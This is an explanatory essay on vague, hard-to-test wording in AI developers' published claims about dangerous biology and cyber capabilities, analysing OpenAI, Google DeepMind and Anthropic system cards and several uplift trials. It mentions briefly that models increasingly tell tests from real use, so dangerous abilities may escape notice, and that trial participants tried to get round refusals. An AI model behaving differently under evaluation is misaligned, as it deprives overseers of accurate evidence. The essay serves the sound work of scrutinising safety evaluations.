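# Vague and untestable wording in AI developers' claims about what their models can do

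## What makes a capability claim testable

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with little training make a biological weapon, or finding and exploiting flaws in software. They publish the results with a verdict, often in words instead of figures. They may say that the model offers "limited uplift", that it "does not meaningfully increase risk", or that the tests "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability. Such phrases fit a wide range of later findings, so if a model proves more capable after release than people had thought, readers may be unable to agree on whether the developer was wrong. Some attribute the vague wording to real uncertainty, others to a wish to avoid accountability. Weighing these views first requires knowing what a more exact statement would have contained.

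### The documents, and why the release text is the record

A capability claim is a developer's published statement about what a model can or cannot do. Most appear in a system card (some developers call it a model card), which the developer publishes with a new model to report its tests, abilities and safeguards.

A system card draws on the developer's safety framework, its standing policy on which abilities call for which safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A framework sets thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with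 unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models in public use at a given date, and in it Anthropic argues how much risk remains after its safeguards. Because risk reports are not timed to model releases, a new model's system card may be the only detailed account of it for some time.

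When a model turns out to have an unexpected ability, the ability should be checked against the text published on the day of release. That text is dated, and the developer wrote it before the public had the model. It also contains the grounds for the release. OpenAI, for example, commits to publishing the scope of its tests, their results and its reasons for deploying the model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says that the state law requires developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, adds that the report may form part of a system card. Later interviews and revised cards can explain the release text but cannot replace it, because the people who produce them already know what happened.

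Test results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability with tools, prompts and repeated attempts. Because these techniques improve after release, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release. If a test result is only a lower bound, finding a further ability later does not contradict the developer's claim. Only a larger gap than expected between tested and later ability could contradict it, and readers can judge that only if the developer said how large a gap to expect.

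### What a testable claim states

A capability claim is testable if it states, or clearly implies, which findings would show it wrong. Two papers explain in detail what this requires. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests (fixed sets of questions or tasks) in chemistry and biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors are at Amazon, covers trials on people. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with a stated alternative. Seven requirements cover much of what the two papers call for.

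- The task. Stanford HAI's *Validating claims about AI* describes companies that test a model on multiple-choice science questions and then make sweeping claims about its "reasoning". A claim about help "with biology" has the same fault. Someone else should be able to set the task again.
- The people. In a model passage by McCaslin and colleagues, a novice has at most an undergraduate degree in science or engineering and belongs to a small group with about $15,000. Gupta and colleagues set a floor as well as a ceiling: for chemistry and biology, at least one completed college-level course but no completed degree.
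- The baseline, meaning the alternative to the model. It may be a search engine, an earlier model or the tools of a certain year. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many thresholds leave open whether the people in the comparison already have AI help.
- The size of the effect, in a unit such as percentage points of success or hours saved.
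- The testing conditions, including elicitation and whether safeguards were on. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, gives an idea of how much depends on them. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research skill went from about 0.15 to about 0.72 once the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.
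- The confidence, as a probability or a range.
- The findings that would refute the claim, preferably on file with someone else before the test begins.

A testable claim does not require exotic science. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. Both had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, with as many attempts as they liked. This description is exact enough that a reader who doubts the five tasks are good evidence about weapons can identify what they object to, and another team can run a different trial that addresses the objection.

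Developers seem to find it hardest to state which findings would refute their claims. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer tells two government institutes beforehand that it will raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions are met, one of which is a rise of at least 30 percentage points in novices' success. They cite the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a statement belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation could conflict with it. For a capability claim, it is enough that developer and critic know before the trial which results would count against it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, looked for such concrete conditions in three system cards and found none.

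Under the same standard, "ruling out" a dangerous ability means showing with evidence that the model is below the threshold. An easy test can provide this evidence. In another example by McCaslin and colleagues, novices average 60% on a multiple-choice test that is probably much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% very likely lacks expert skill. A higher score proves little, and harder tests are then needed. The method stops working when a test is saturated, which means that models score so high that the test no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones.

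### Two phrases, word by word

The phrase "may provide limited uplift" is consistent with a trial that finds a small effect and with one that finds none, because "may" allows for no uplift. The phrase also doesn't specify whether the recipient is a student or a trained virologist, whether the safeguards are working or have been bypassed, or whether the period is one evening or several months. "Limited" sets no upper figure for the uplift.

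Organisations do not agree on what "uplift" means, although it looks like the only technical term of the four. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI, whereas OpenAI has used the word for differences between successive versions of a model. Even within a single study, Gupta and colleagues had to separate help with drawing up a plan from scratch from help with improving an existing plan, and they measured each with its own comparison. The phrase therefore hints at only one of the seven items, size, and gives no information on the other six.

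"Does not meaningfully increase risk" states no level of confidence, although it sounds firmer because it is a flat denial. The word "meaningfully" allows for some increase and leaves the developer to decide which increases matter. The claim also needs a baseline, which could be a world without AI, the developer's previous model, or the models that rivals already sell. If the baseline is rivals' models and they release strong ones without safeguards, the baseline risk rises and the same new model adds less.

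The word "risk" does the most to make a capability claim hard to disprove with later discoveries, because risk also depends on how many people would attempt the harm and how well the safeguards hold. If someone shows that a model can do far more than its developer believed, the developer can reply, perhaps correctly, that the safeguards kept the risk where it was. Precision can also vary within one document. OpenAI defines "severe harm" by scale, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but gives no figure for what it means for a capability to "meaningfully" increase the risk of such harm.

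A developer making a testable capability claim might write: "We are 90% confident that fewer than 15% of novices using this model without safeguards would complete the following task in eight weeks, compared with 5% using internet search alone. A trial of at least 100 novices in which 25% or more succeed would show that we are wrong."

### Kinds of hedge

Gradable words such as "meaningful", "limited" and "significant" refer to a scale without specifying a point on it. They are common in the frameworks. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make certain weapons, although elsewhere it ties "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress to a doubling of the rate. Attempts to define such words sometimes rely on another gradable word. Gupta and colleagues, for example, call uplift material if it is statistically significant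 and "of meaningful magnitude".

Gradable words have some testable content. "Limited", for example, excludes very large effects. If a trial found that a model raised novices' success rate from 5% to 90%, hardly anyone would accept "limited" as a description, and a developer who had used the word would have been wrong. But it is unclear whether the word covers mid-sized effects, where most disputed findings are likely to fall.

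A claim that a model "may", "could" or "might" do something is true unless it is impossible for the model to do it. The claim still conveys some information, because a developer is unlikely to mention a possibility it thinks absurd, but research in other fields has found that readers attach very different probabilities to these words.

Denials of certainty describe the developer's evidence and leave open what the model can do. A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" an ability can be true whether or not the model has it, because the developer admits only that it could not show the ability was absent at the time. To refute the statement, a critic would have to prove that the evidence available then already settled the matter. Showing that the model is weak does not refute it, just as showing that a model is strong does not easily refute "limited". Developers can still act on the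 phrase. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out its highest level of cyber ability in a coming model, and it tightened security and paused some internal work as a result. "No definitive evidence" is also a denial of certainty, but it reassures readers instead of warning them. It is compatible with strong evidence that falls short of proof, and with a lack of evidence from people who barely looked.

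A missing baseline is harder to notice than a suspicious word. The claim "The model increases novices' success by ten percentage points" contains a number, but it cannot be checked until the developer says what the novices would otherwise have used. When developers do name baselines, the years differ. OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021 for biology and with its own researchers' situation in 2024 for AI research. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because tools improve, the same model offers more uplift over an older baseline than over a newer one.

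### Measuring surprise

Information theory has a measure of how surprising a capability discovered after release was. If the document implied a probability p for a result, the surprise of that result is −log₂ p bits. A result with an even chance has 1 bit of surprise, one with a one-in-four chance has 2 bits, and each additional bit means the result was half as likely.

Suppose that a later trial gives a model to 100 novices and that 30 of them succeed at the task. At release the developer had written that it was 90% confident the rate was under 15%, against 5% without the model. That claim has plainly missed. If the true rate were as high as 15%, a trial of this size would produce 30 or more successes about once in ten thousand times. The developer had left at most a 10% chance for all rates of 15% and above, so the surprise is at least −log₂ 0.10, or 3.3 bits. (How much more depends on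 how the developer would have spread that last 10%, which the claim leaves open.)

The size of the trial matters. If six of 20 novices succeed, the observed rate is 30%, but a true rate of 15% would produce six or more successes about one time in fifteen, so the developer could reasonably attribute the result to luck. A single miss doesn't show carelessness either. A developer who makes ten separate claims at 90% confidence, and judges its own confidence well, should expect to be wrong about once. When claims include figures, readers can count how often a developer is right across many of them.

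If the claim said "limited uplift" instead of giving figures, readers could disagree about how surprising the result was. One reader might take the phrase to mean a few percentage points above the 5% baseline and give a result like this one a 2% chance, which makes the surprise 5.6 bits. Another might take it to mean anything well short of an expert's performance and give the same result a 50% chance, which makes it 1 bit. These probabilities are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on their exact values. The wording doesn't favour either reading, so the developer can say that the result fits what it meant, and a critic can say that it falls far outside.

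A developer can make a testable claim even with hardly any evidence. It could have written that the success rate might lie anywhere between 0 and 60%, with every value equally likely. A rate of 30% or more would then have had a probability of 50%, which makes its surprise 1 bit for every reader. The developer would have fared as well as under the most generous reading of "limited uplift". But the public would have known on the day of release that such a result was as likely as not, and might have objected to the release.

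### Vague, ambiguous, uncertain, strategic

A forecast with a wide range can be clear even though it is uncertain. An author is uncertain when evidence is lacking. Wording is vague when it has no sharp boundary. Ten percentage points of uplift may count as "limited" and 60 does not, but there is no exact point in between where "limited" stops. Wording is ambiguous when it has two or more readings. If the baseline is 5%, "raises the success rate by 30%" can mean a new rate of 6.5% or 35%. Both readings are exact, but the reader cannot tell which one the author intended.

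Vagueness and uncertainty can occur separately. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) compared people who had a ChatGPT model and the internet with people who had only the internet, and stated plainly that the pilot study was too small for statistically significant results. Readers learn what remains unknown and why. A developer that measured an uplift of 12 points in a large trial and described it only as "limited" would be vague without being uncertain. Often a claim is both. When Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds, it added that ruling this out was becoming harder and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". This statement is frank about the uncertainty but leaves readers to guess how uncertain the company was.

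Developers can fix a vague claim by giving a number or a range, and an ambiguous one by defining its terms. An uncertain claim needs more evidence or, failing that, an interval that accurately reflects the uncertainty.

Vagueness is strategic when an author could have been more precise but chose to be vague because it served them. Both parts need evidence. Whether the author could have been more precise is sometimes easy to check, as when a developer's own test produced a figure but the system card contains only an adjective. Stein-Perlman, who reviews developers' published claims independently, thinks it "should be easy" for companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. One answer from developers is that some details could help an attacker, although McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving those details to an independent body and publishing that body's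 confirmation. Another is Anthropic's statement that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. If so, an exact criterion was not available, and its absence is not evidence of strategic vagueness.

Motive is harder to establish. Wording that benefits the developer is not enough to show it, because vagueness protects almost any author, including one who never thought about it. Haste can also produce vague wording, and McCaslin and colleagues describe teams that test and review models under intense time pressure. Better evidence would be a draft containing figures that the published version omits, or a refusal to clarify when a reviewer asks. A pattern over several releases would also be strong evidence, if the same developer gave numbers only when they were reassuring and otherwise used adjectives.

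## OpenAI's 2024 biology trial and the phrase "mild uplift"

On 31 January 2024 OpenAI published a randomised trial of whether GPT-4, then its most powerful model, helped people find information about making biological threats. With 100 participants, it was the largest study of its kind that OpenAI knew of. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) summed up the result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. OpenAI also published the figures behind this phrase, so readers can check whether "mild" is accurate.

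### What OpenAI measured

Fifty of the participants were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4, which made four groups of 25. The experts' version of GPT-4 answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its refusals. Each participant worked alone, in a supervised session of up to five hours, on five written tasks that covered the stages from idea to release and involved no laboratory work.

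Outside specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which came from people with access to the model. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and asked participants how hard they found the tasks. Only accuracy and completeness improved. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41.

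OpenAI then ran a t-test for each measure, task and group. A t-test checks whether a gap between two averages is larger than chance would usually produce. When researchers run many tests, a few will look significant by luck, so OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% cut-off by the number of tests. None of the differences met this stricter cut-off. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone and without the correction.

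OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, to judge whether the gain mattered in practice. More people did so with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences were again not statistically significant. In an appendix, OpenAI called the effect on the experts' combined count of high scores "moderately large". The summary used only the word "mild", which described the effect on average scores.

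### How wide the interval was

The width of the interval around an average difference depends on the number of people and on how much their scores vary. For illustration, assume that experts' total accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. (If OpenAI's footnote refers to the experts, the true figure cannot have been much higher, or the uncorrected test would have failed too.) With 25 people, the standard error of each group's average is 1.8/√25, or 0.36 points. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is √(0.36² + 0.36²), or 0.51. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction:

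0.88 ± 2.01 × 0.51 = 0.88 ± 1.02

The experts' true gain could therefore plausibly lie between −0.14 and 1.90 points. With the same spread, the students' interval runs from −0.77 to 1.27. Halving the width of either interval would take four times as many participants.

"Mild" could describe either the estimate of 0.88 or the upper end of the interval, 1.90, and OpenAI's text supports both readings. Its findings report "mild uplifts", which describes the estimates, but "at most a mild uplift" sounds like an upper limit, which should refer to the top of the interval. If "mild" means about 0.9 points, the trial did not justify "at most", because it could not exclude a gain twice as large. "At most" is fair if "mild" extends to 1.9 points, but few readers would guess that the word covers a gain that would lift an average score of 6 almost to the level OpenAI had chosen as concerning.

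A larger repeat of the trial, with GPT-4 and similar experts and tasks, could have told the two readings apart.

| 95% interval for experts' gain in a larger repeat | If "mild" meant the estimate (about 0.9) | If "mild" meant the upper end (up to about 1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 points | Contradicted | Not contradicted |
| 0.6 to 1.2 points | Not contradicted | Not contradicted |
| 1.3 to 1.7 points | Contradicted | Not contradicted |
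| 2.2 to 2.8 points | Contradicted | Contradicted |

These limits come from the assumed spread. OpenAI set no such limits. It wrote that it was uncertain how meaningful the increases were and that the field needed research on what size of effect would matter. This was frank, but it meant "mild" had no agreed scale.

A later trial at Amazon showed that a developer can set a threshold beforehand. Gupta and colleagues required a material uplift to have a "meaningful magnitude", which they defined as at least 10% of the measure's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, that is 0.9 points. OpenAI's estimate for experts would have fallen just short of this threshold, while the upper end of the illustrative interval is more than double it.

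### The dispute over the statistics

Readers took the phrase in different ways. Semafor reported that GPT-4 made creating a bioweapon only "slightly easier", and *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the additional risk as "negligible". Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that OpenAI had concluded the chatbot gave users no advantage in planning. None of these is quite what OpenAI reported, and Walsh's account omits the uplift entirely.

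The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the results should worry people. He called the footnote on the Bonferroni correction "extremely dubious". He argued that researchers need the correction when they search through many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He guessed that the mistake was inadvertent, but it had made a significant result look like a null one.

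Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests. If OpenAI corrected for all 50, the significance cut-off fell from 5% to 0.1%. With the spread assumed above, the experts' gain in total accuracy would then have had to reach about 1.7 points to be significant, instead of about 0.85. The observed gain was 0.88 points, which would be significant without the correction but not with it.

Marcus's argument is the stronger one, given the trial's purpose. OpenAI wanted a "tripwire" that would warn of danger, and wrote that missing a real effect may therefore be far worse than a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms but causes more misses. On the other hand, anyone who picks out the experts' accuracy after seeing that it showed the largest gain is doing some of the searching that the correction guards against. Marcus's own remedy, a larger group of experts and a single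 test registered in advance, would have avoided both problems.

Marcus also objected that the cut-off of 8 out of 10 was arbitrary and discarded information, and that nobody knew how scores in the exercise related to real-world success. Even so, he found the results above the cut-off alarming. On the formulation task, four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8, against one of 25 without it, which he described as a fourfold rise. The counts are too small to support that claim. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 31, and if the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about one time in six. Marcus added that experts with the model did better on all five tasks, which has a probability of one in 32 if each task is a coin toss. But the same people did all five tasks, so a few unusually good researchers in the GPT-4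 group could have raised its results on every task.

OpenAI had already conceded part of the criticism in its footnote and its warning against relying on statistical significance. Walsh mentioned no further reply in his account of the dispute two months later. He also criticized the marking because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, so someone who knew most of the answer could score about as low as someone who knew none of it.

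The significance tests cannot show whether the uplift was mild, regardless of who is right about the correction, because they only assess whether an effect differs from zero. An uplift of 0.88 points could be significant and still mild, and a large uplift could fail to reach significance.

### What later trials measured

Small trials continued to give wide intervals. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. After two attempts each, four of the five people with ChatGPT had finished a laboratory task, compared with three of the five without it. The difference was 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −31 to 60. The researchers also helped anyone who got stuck, and most of the comparison group finished, which left little room to detect a benefit from the model.

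*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial with 153 novices, held in the summer of 2025, that had the opposite problem. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, which was how many people would complete all three core tasks in a sequence modelled on producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with the models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

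So few people succeeded that even a trial of this size could provide little evidence on the main measure. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates it observed, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

People with access to the AI models did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without access. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. People with the models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. To use more of the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95%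 interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The team, too, used adjectives to summarize its result, describing a "modest performance benefit" and no substantial increase in completion. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports "some confidence there was not a large effect". But the intervals appear alongside, so readers can see what size of effect "large" refers to. Whether an effect sounds large also depends on the unit. Applied to the 6.6% who succeeded without the models, a ratio of 2.62 would give a success rate of about 17%. Someone could call that a near-tripling or, more modestly, a gain of under 11 percentage points.

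This trial also produced a record of what people expected, which OpenAI's had lacked. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict them, as described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Most expected the models to help much more than they did. The median forecasts were 12% success without the models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

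Researchers still disagree about why the models helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that text cannot teach, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause in the chat transcripts and notebooks. On one task, the trial's records suggested that 56 people with the models had got past planning. The reanalysis found that only 29 had a workable plan, and that wrong advice from the models was often the reason the others did not. Of those 29, 12 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift.

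Models already gave novices a large gain on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This trial had fewer participants than OpenAI's but a clearer result, partly because the effect was large. Ten participants also answered many questions both with and without the models, which removes much of the noise from differences between people. The trial's weaknesses were that participants knew which condition they were in and a few found some of the questions online.

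Gupta and colleagues had 527 participants write attack plans and found that an unreleased Amazon model gave no material uplift in biology, though it did for radiological weapons. They counted uplift as material only if it was both statistically significant and above a minimum size, so the negative result doesn't show that the biological uplift was zero.

### Whether any of this counts for or against "mild"

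Strictly, none of this evidence tests OpenAI's claim, which was about how much GPT-4 helped with written tasks compared with the internet. Zhang and colleagues used similar tasks and found an effect too large to call mild, but with much stronger models. The laboratory trial also used stronger models, and it measured a different skill. Both studies are relevant to whether "mild" still held for later models. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that future systems might give sizeable help, and by early 2025 it described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

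Only a larger trial with GPT-4 could have tested the original claim, and developers have little reason to run one on a model they have replaced. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, writes in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

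Righetti adds that the trial helped establish a baseline for novices' ability. If a later trial finds an uplift of, say, 15 percentage points, he expects people to better understand what it implies for biosecurity and policy. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to suppose that a repeat found 25% success with the models and 5% without. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

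## Three developers' biology and cyber claims in spring 2025

In April and May 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a conclusion about whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI's 2024 trial had at least produced figures that readers could compare with the word "mild". This time only Anthropic reported a trial with human participants, and the other two relied mainly on sets of questions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind placed their new models below the threshold. Anthropic did the same for one of its two models and said it could not do so for the other.

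### OpenAI: "on the cusp"

In the system card for its o3 model, dated 16 April, OpenAI (2025) wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. A model with that ability would reach the High threshold, and OpenAI expected models to do so "in the near future". It also wrote that o3 could already help experts plan to reproduce a known threat, but it considered this risk limited because such experts know so much anyway.

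OpenAI reported four biology tests. On long questions about the stages of making a biological threat, a version of o3 trained to answer dangerous requests scored above 20% at every stage, and OpenAI noted that the test was nearing saturation. On 350 multiple-choice questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, every model beat the human average of 40%, including the much older GPT-4o. On the third test, which used 108 laboratory protocols with planted errors, 19 scientists with doctorates had a median score of 42% and a consensus score of 54%. Only one version of o3, with web browsing and without refusals, beat the median, and no model beat the consensus. On the last test, which covered knowledge that people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down, o3 scored above 63%, a score only the top fifth of experts exceeded, but below the experts' consensus score of 80%.

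OpenAI's o3 did better than the typical human on two tests and mostly worse on a third. OpenAI did not explain how these results showed that o3 was "on the cusp", or what score would have meant it had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, published in February for a model that searches the web and writes reports, has the same sentence. The best score on the protocol test rose from 28% at that time to above 42% by April, but OpenAI kept the same wording.

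Readers disagreed about whether OpenAI's sentence was a warning. The blogger TheZvi, in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, summarised it as saying that o3 was "on the cusp of having dangerous capabilities". Zach Stein-Perlman, in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, took it as a denial, summarising it as a claim that OpenAI's models "don't meaningfully uplift novices". Both summaries are fair, because "on the cusp" implies that a model is close to having a capability but does not have it yet.

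### Google DeepMind: "does not yet consistently or completely"

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card, so there is no text from the day of release to check. Critics told Fortune that this broke commitments the company had made to the US government and at an international summit (*Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation*, 2025). Google later published a short card. In Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, Bankston, an AI governance expert, said the card's lateness and gaps suggested that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing". He added that Google might instead now be holding results back until a model is open to all users. Google was still calling Gemini 2.5 Pro a preview.

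The biology claim appears in the 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). A model reaches Google's first threshold for biology, which it calls a critical capability level, if it can "significantly assist" someone with few resources, giving them a "substantial increase" in their ability to cause mass casualties compared with having no generative AI. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro offered "incremental uplift" over searching open sources but "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages".

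This wording would still be true of a model that got users past every bottleneck four times out of five, because it would not do so "consistently", and of one that solved nine bottlenecks out of ten, because it would not do so "completely". Elsewhere in the card Google wrote "all key bottleneck steps", and that version is true if the model reliably fails at a single step. The claim is reassuring if that step stops an attacker, but Google did not name the steps or give the success rates.

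Google reported the model's scores on six multiple-choice sets in biology and chemistry, where it beat all earlier Gemini models, but gave no human scores for comparison. Google explained that these questions cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. The high scores were therefore inconclusive, and the verdict had to depend on an expert assessment of the model's answers to open-ended questions, which Google described only in words.

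Google did explain its safety margin. It compares test results with internal alert thresholds that it sets well below the critical levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for biology, and Google concluded that models developed before its next regular round of tests were unlikely to reach the critical level.

### Anthropic: "below the thresholds of concern"

In May, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and the stronger Claude Opus 4 with a joint system card. At the time, it called its biological weapons threshold ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Anthropic wrote in the card that Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern" for ASL-3. It could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached ASL-3, so it released that model with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

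Anthropic published more evidence than the other two developers. In its trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed no other trial of this kind, evidently not counting OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4. Anthropic also published a threshold for most of its other tests.

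| Test | Published threshold | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to the internet-only group | Up to 2.8 times: acceptable; 5 times or more: significant added risk | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2, five attempts | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
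| Virology questions with images | Average expert score, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Below | Human level on three |
| DNA designs that evade screening | One working design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |

Sonnet 4 was not below every threshold in this list. It beat the experts on the virology questions, a test that Anthropic considered saturated because an earlier Claude model had already passed it. On both long virology tasks it scored between the two limits, where Anthropic's own rule requires further evaluation. Anthropic noted only that Sonnet 4 stayed under the upper limit. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* was more explicit, saying that a score of 69.7% on a similar test alone "cannot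 conclusively rule out ASL-3". "Below the thresholds of concern" must therefore refer either to the upper limits or to an overall judgement, and Anthropic did not specify which.

The trial's thresholds are also odd, because they may have been impossible to reach. Anthropic set the level for "significant additional risk" at five times the score of people without Claude, who averaged 25%. As Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, that is 125%. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, but if scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached this level. Anthropic also offered an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means 80 percentage points, it would require a score of 105%, which would also be out of reach.

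Anthropic reported the averages with margins, 25% ± 13% for the internet-only group and 42% ± 11% for the group with Sonnet 4, but did not define the ± in its account of the trial. If the margins are 95% intervals, the true ratio for Sonnet 4 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.95 to 3.0, which extends above the acceptable limit of 2.8. If they are standard deviations among about nine people, the range is roughly 1.1 to 2.6, which is within the limit. Anthropic also disclosed that the trial used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4, and said it did not expect further testing to change its decision.

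Opus 4, at 2.53 times, was also within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged this "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3. The line separating the two models in practice must have been between 1.70 and 2.53, and it is not among the published thresholds. Anthropic departed from those thresholds in the cautious direction, and other results supported its decision, including the score of 83% on a virology task, which *AI and biological risk*, an outside reading of the card, also highlighted. Ho and Berg thought the public evidence was weak overall but still found the precaution largely justified, because the tests left the danger plausible.

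Anthropic stressed that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold. One commenter under *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* was confused about the difference between a model that has reached ASL-3 and one that the company treats as if it had. Users get the same safeguards either way, but saying that a model has reached ASL-3 is a claim about its capabilities, which a later trial could contradict, whereas treating it as if it had is a decision by the company.

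### Stein-Perlman's critique

In June 2025 Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the developers had left out the main step of their argument, an explanation of why their models' results indicated safety. They published the results, many of which looked strong, and then gave a reassuring conclusion.

He wrote that o3 matched or clearly beat the experts on three of its four biology tests. That is too strong, because almost every version of o3 scored below the median scientist on the protocol test. But the weak result doesn't make OpenAI's argument sound, because OpenAI never gave it as the reason for the verdict. If it had, readers could have checked the next model's score on that test and known what a rise would mean.

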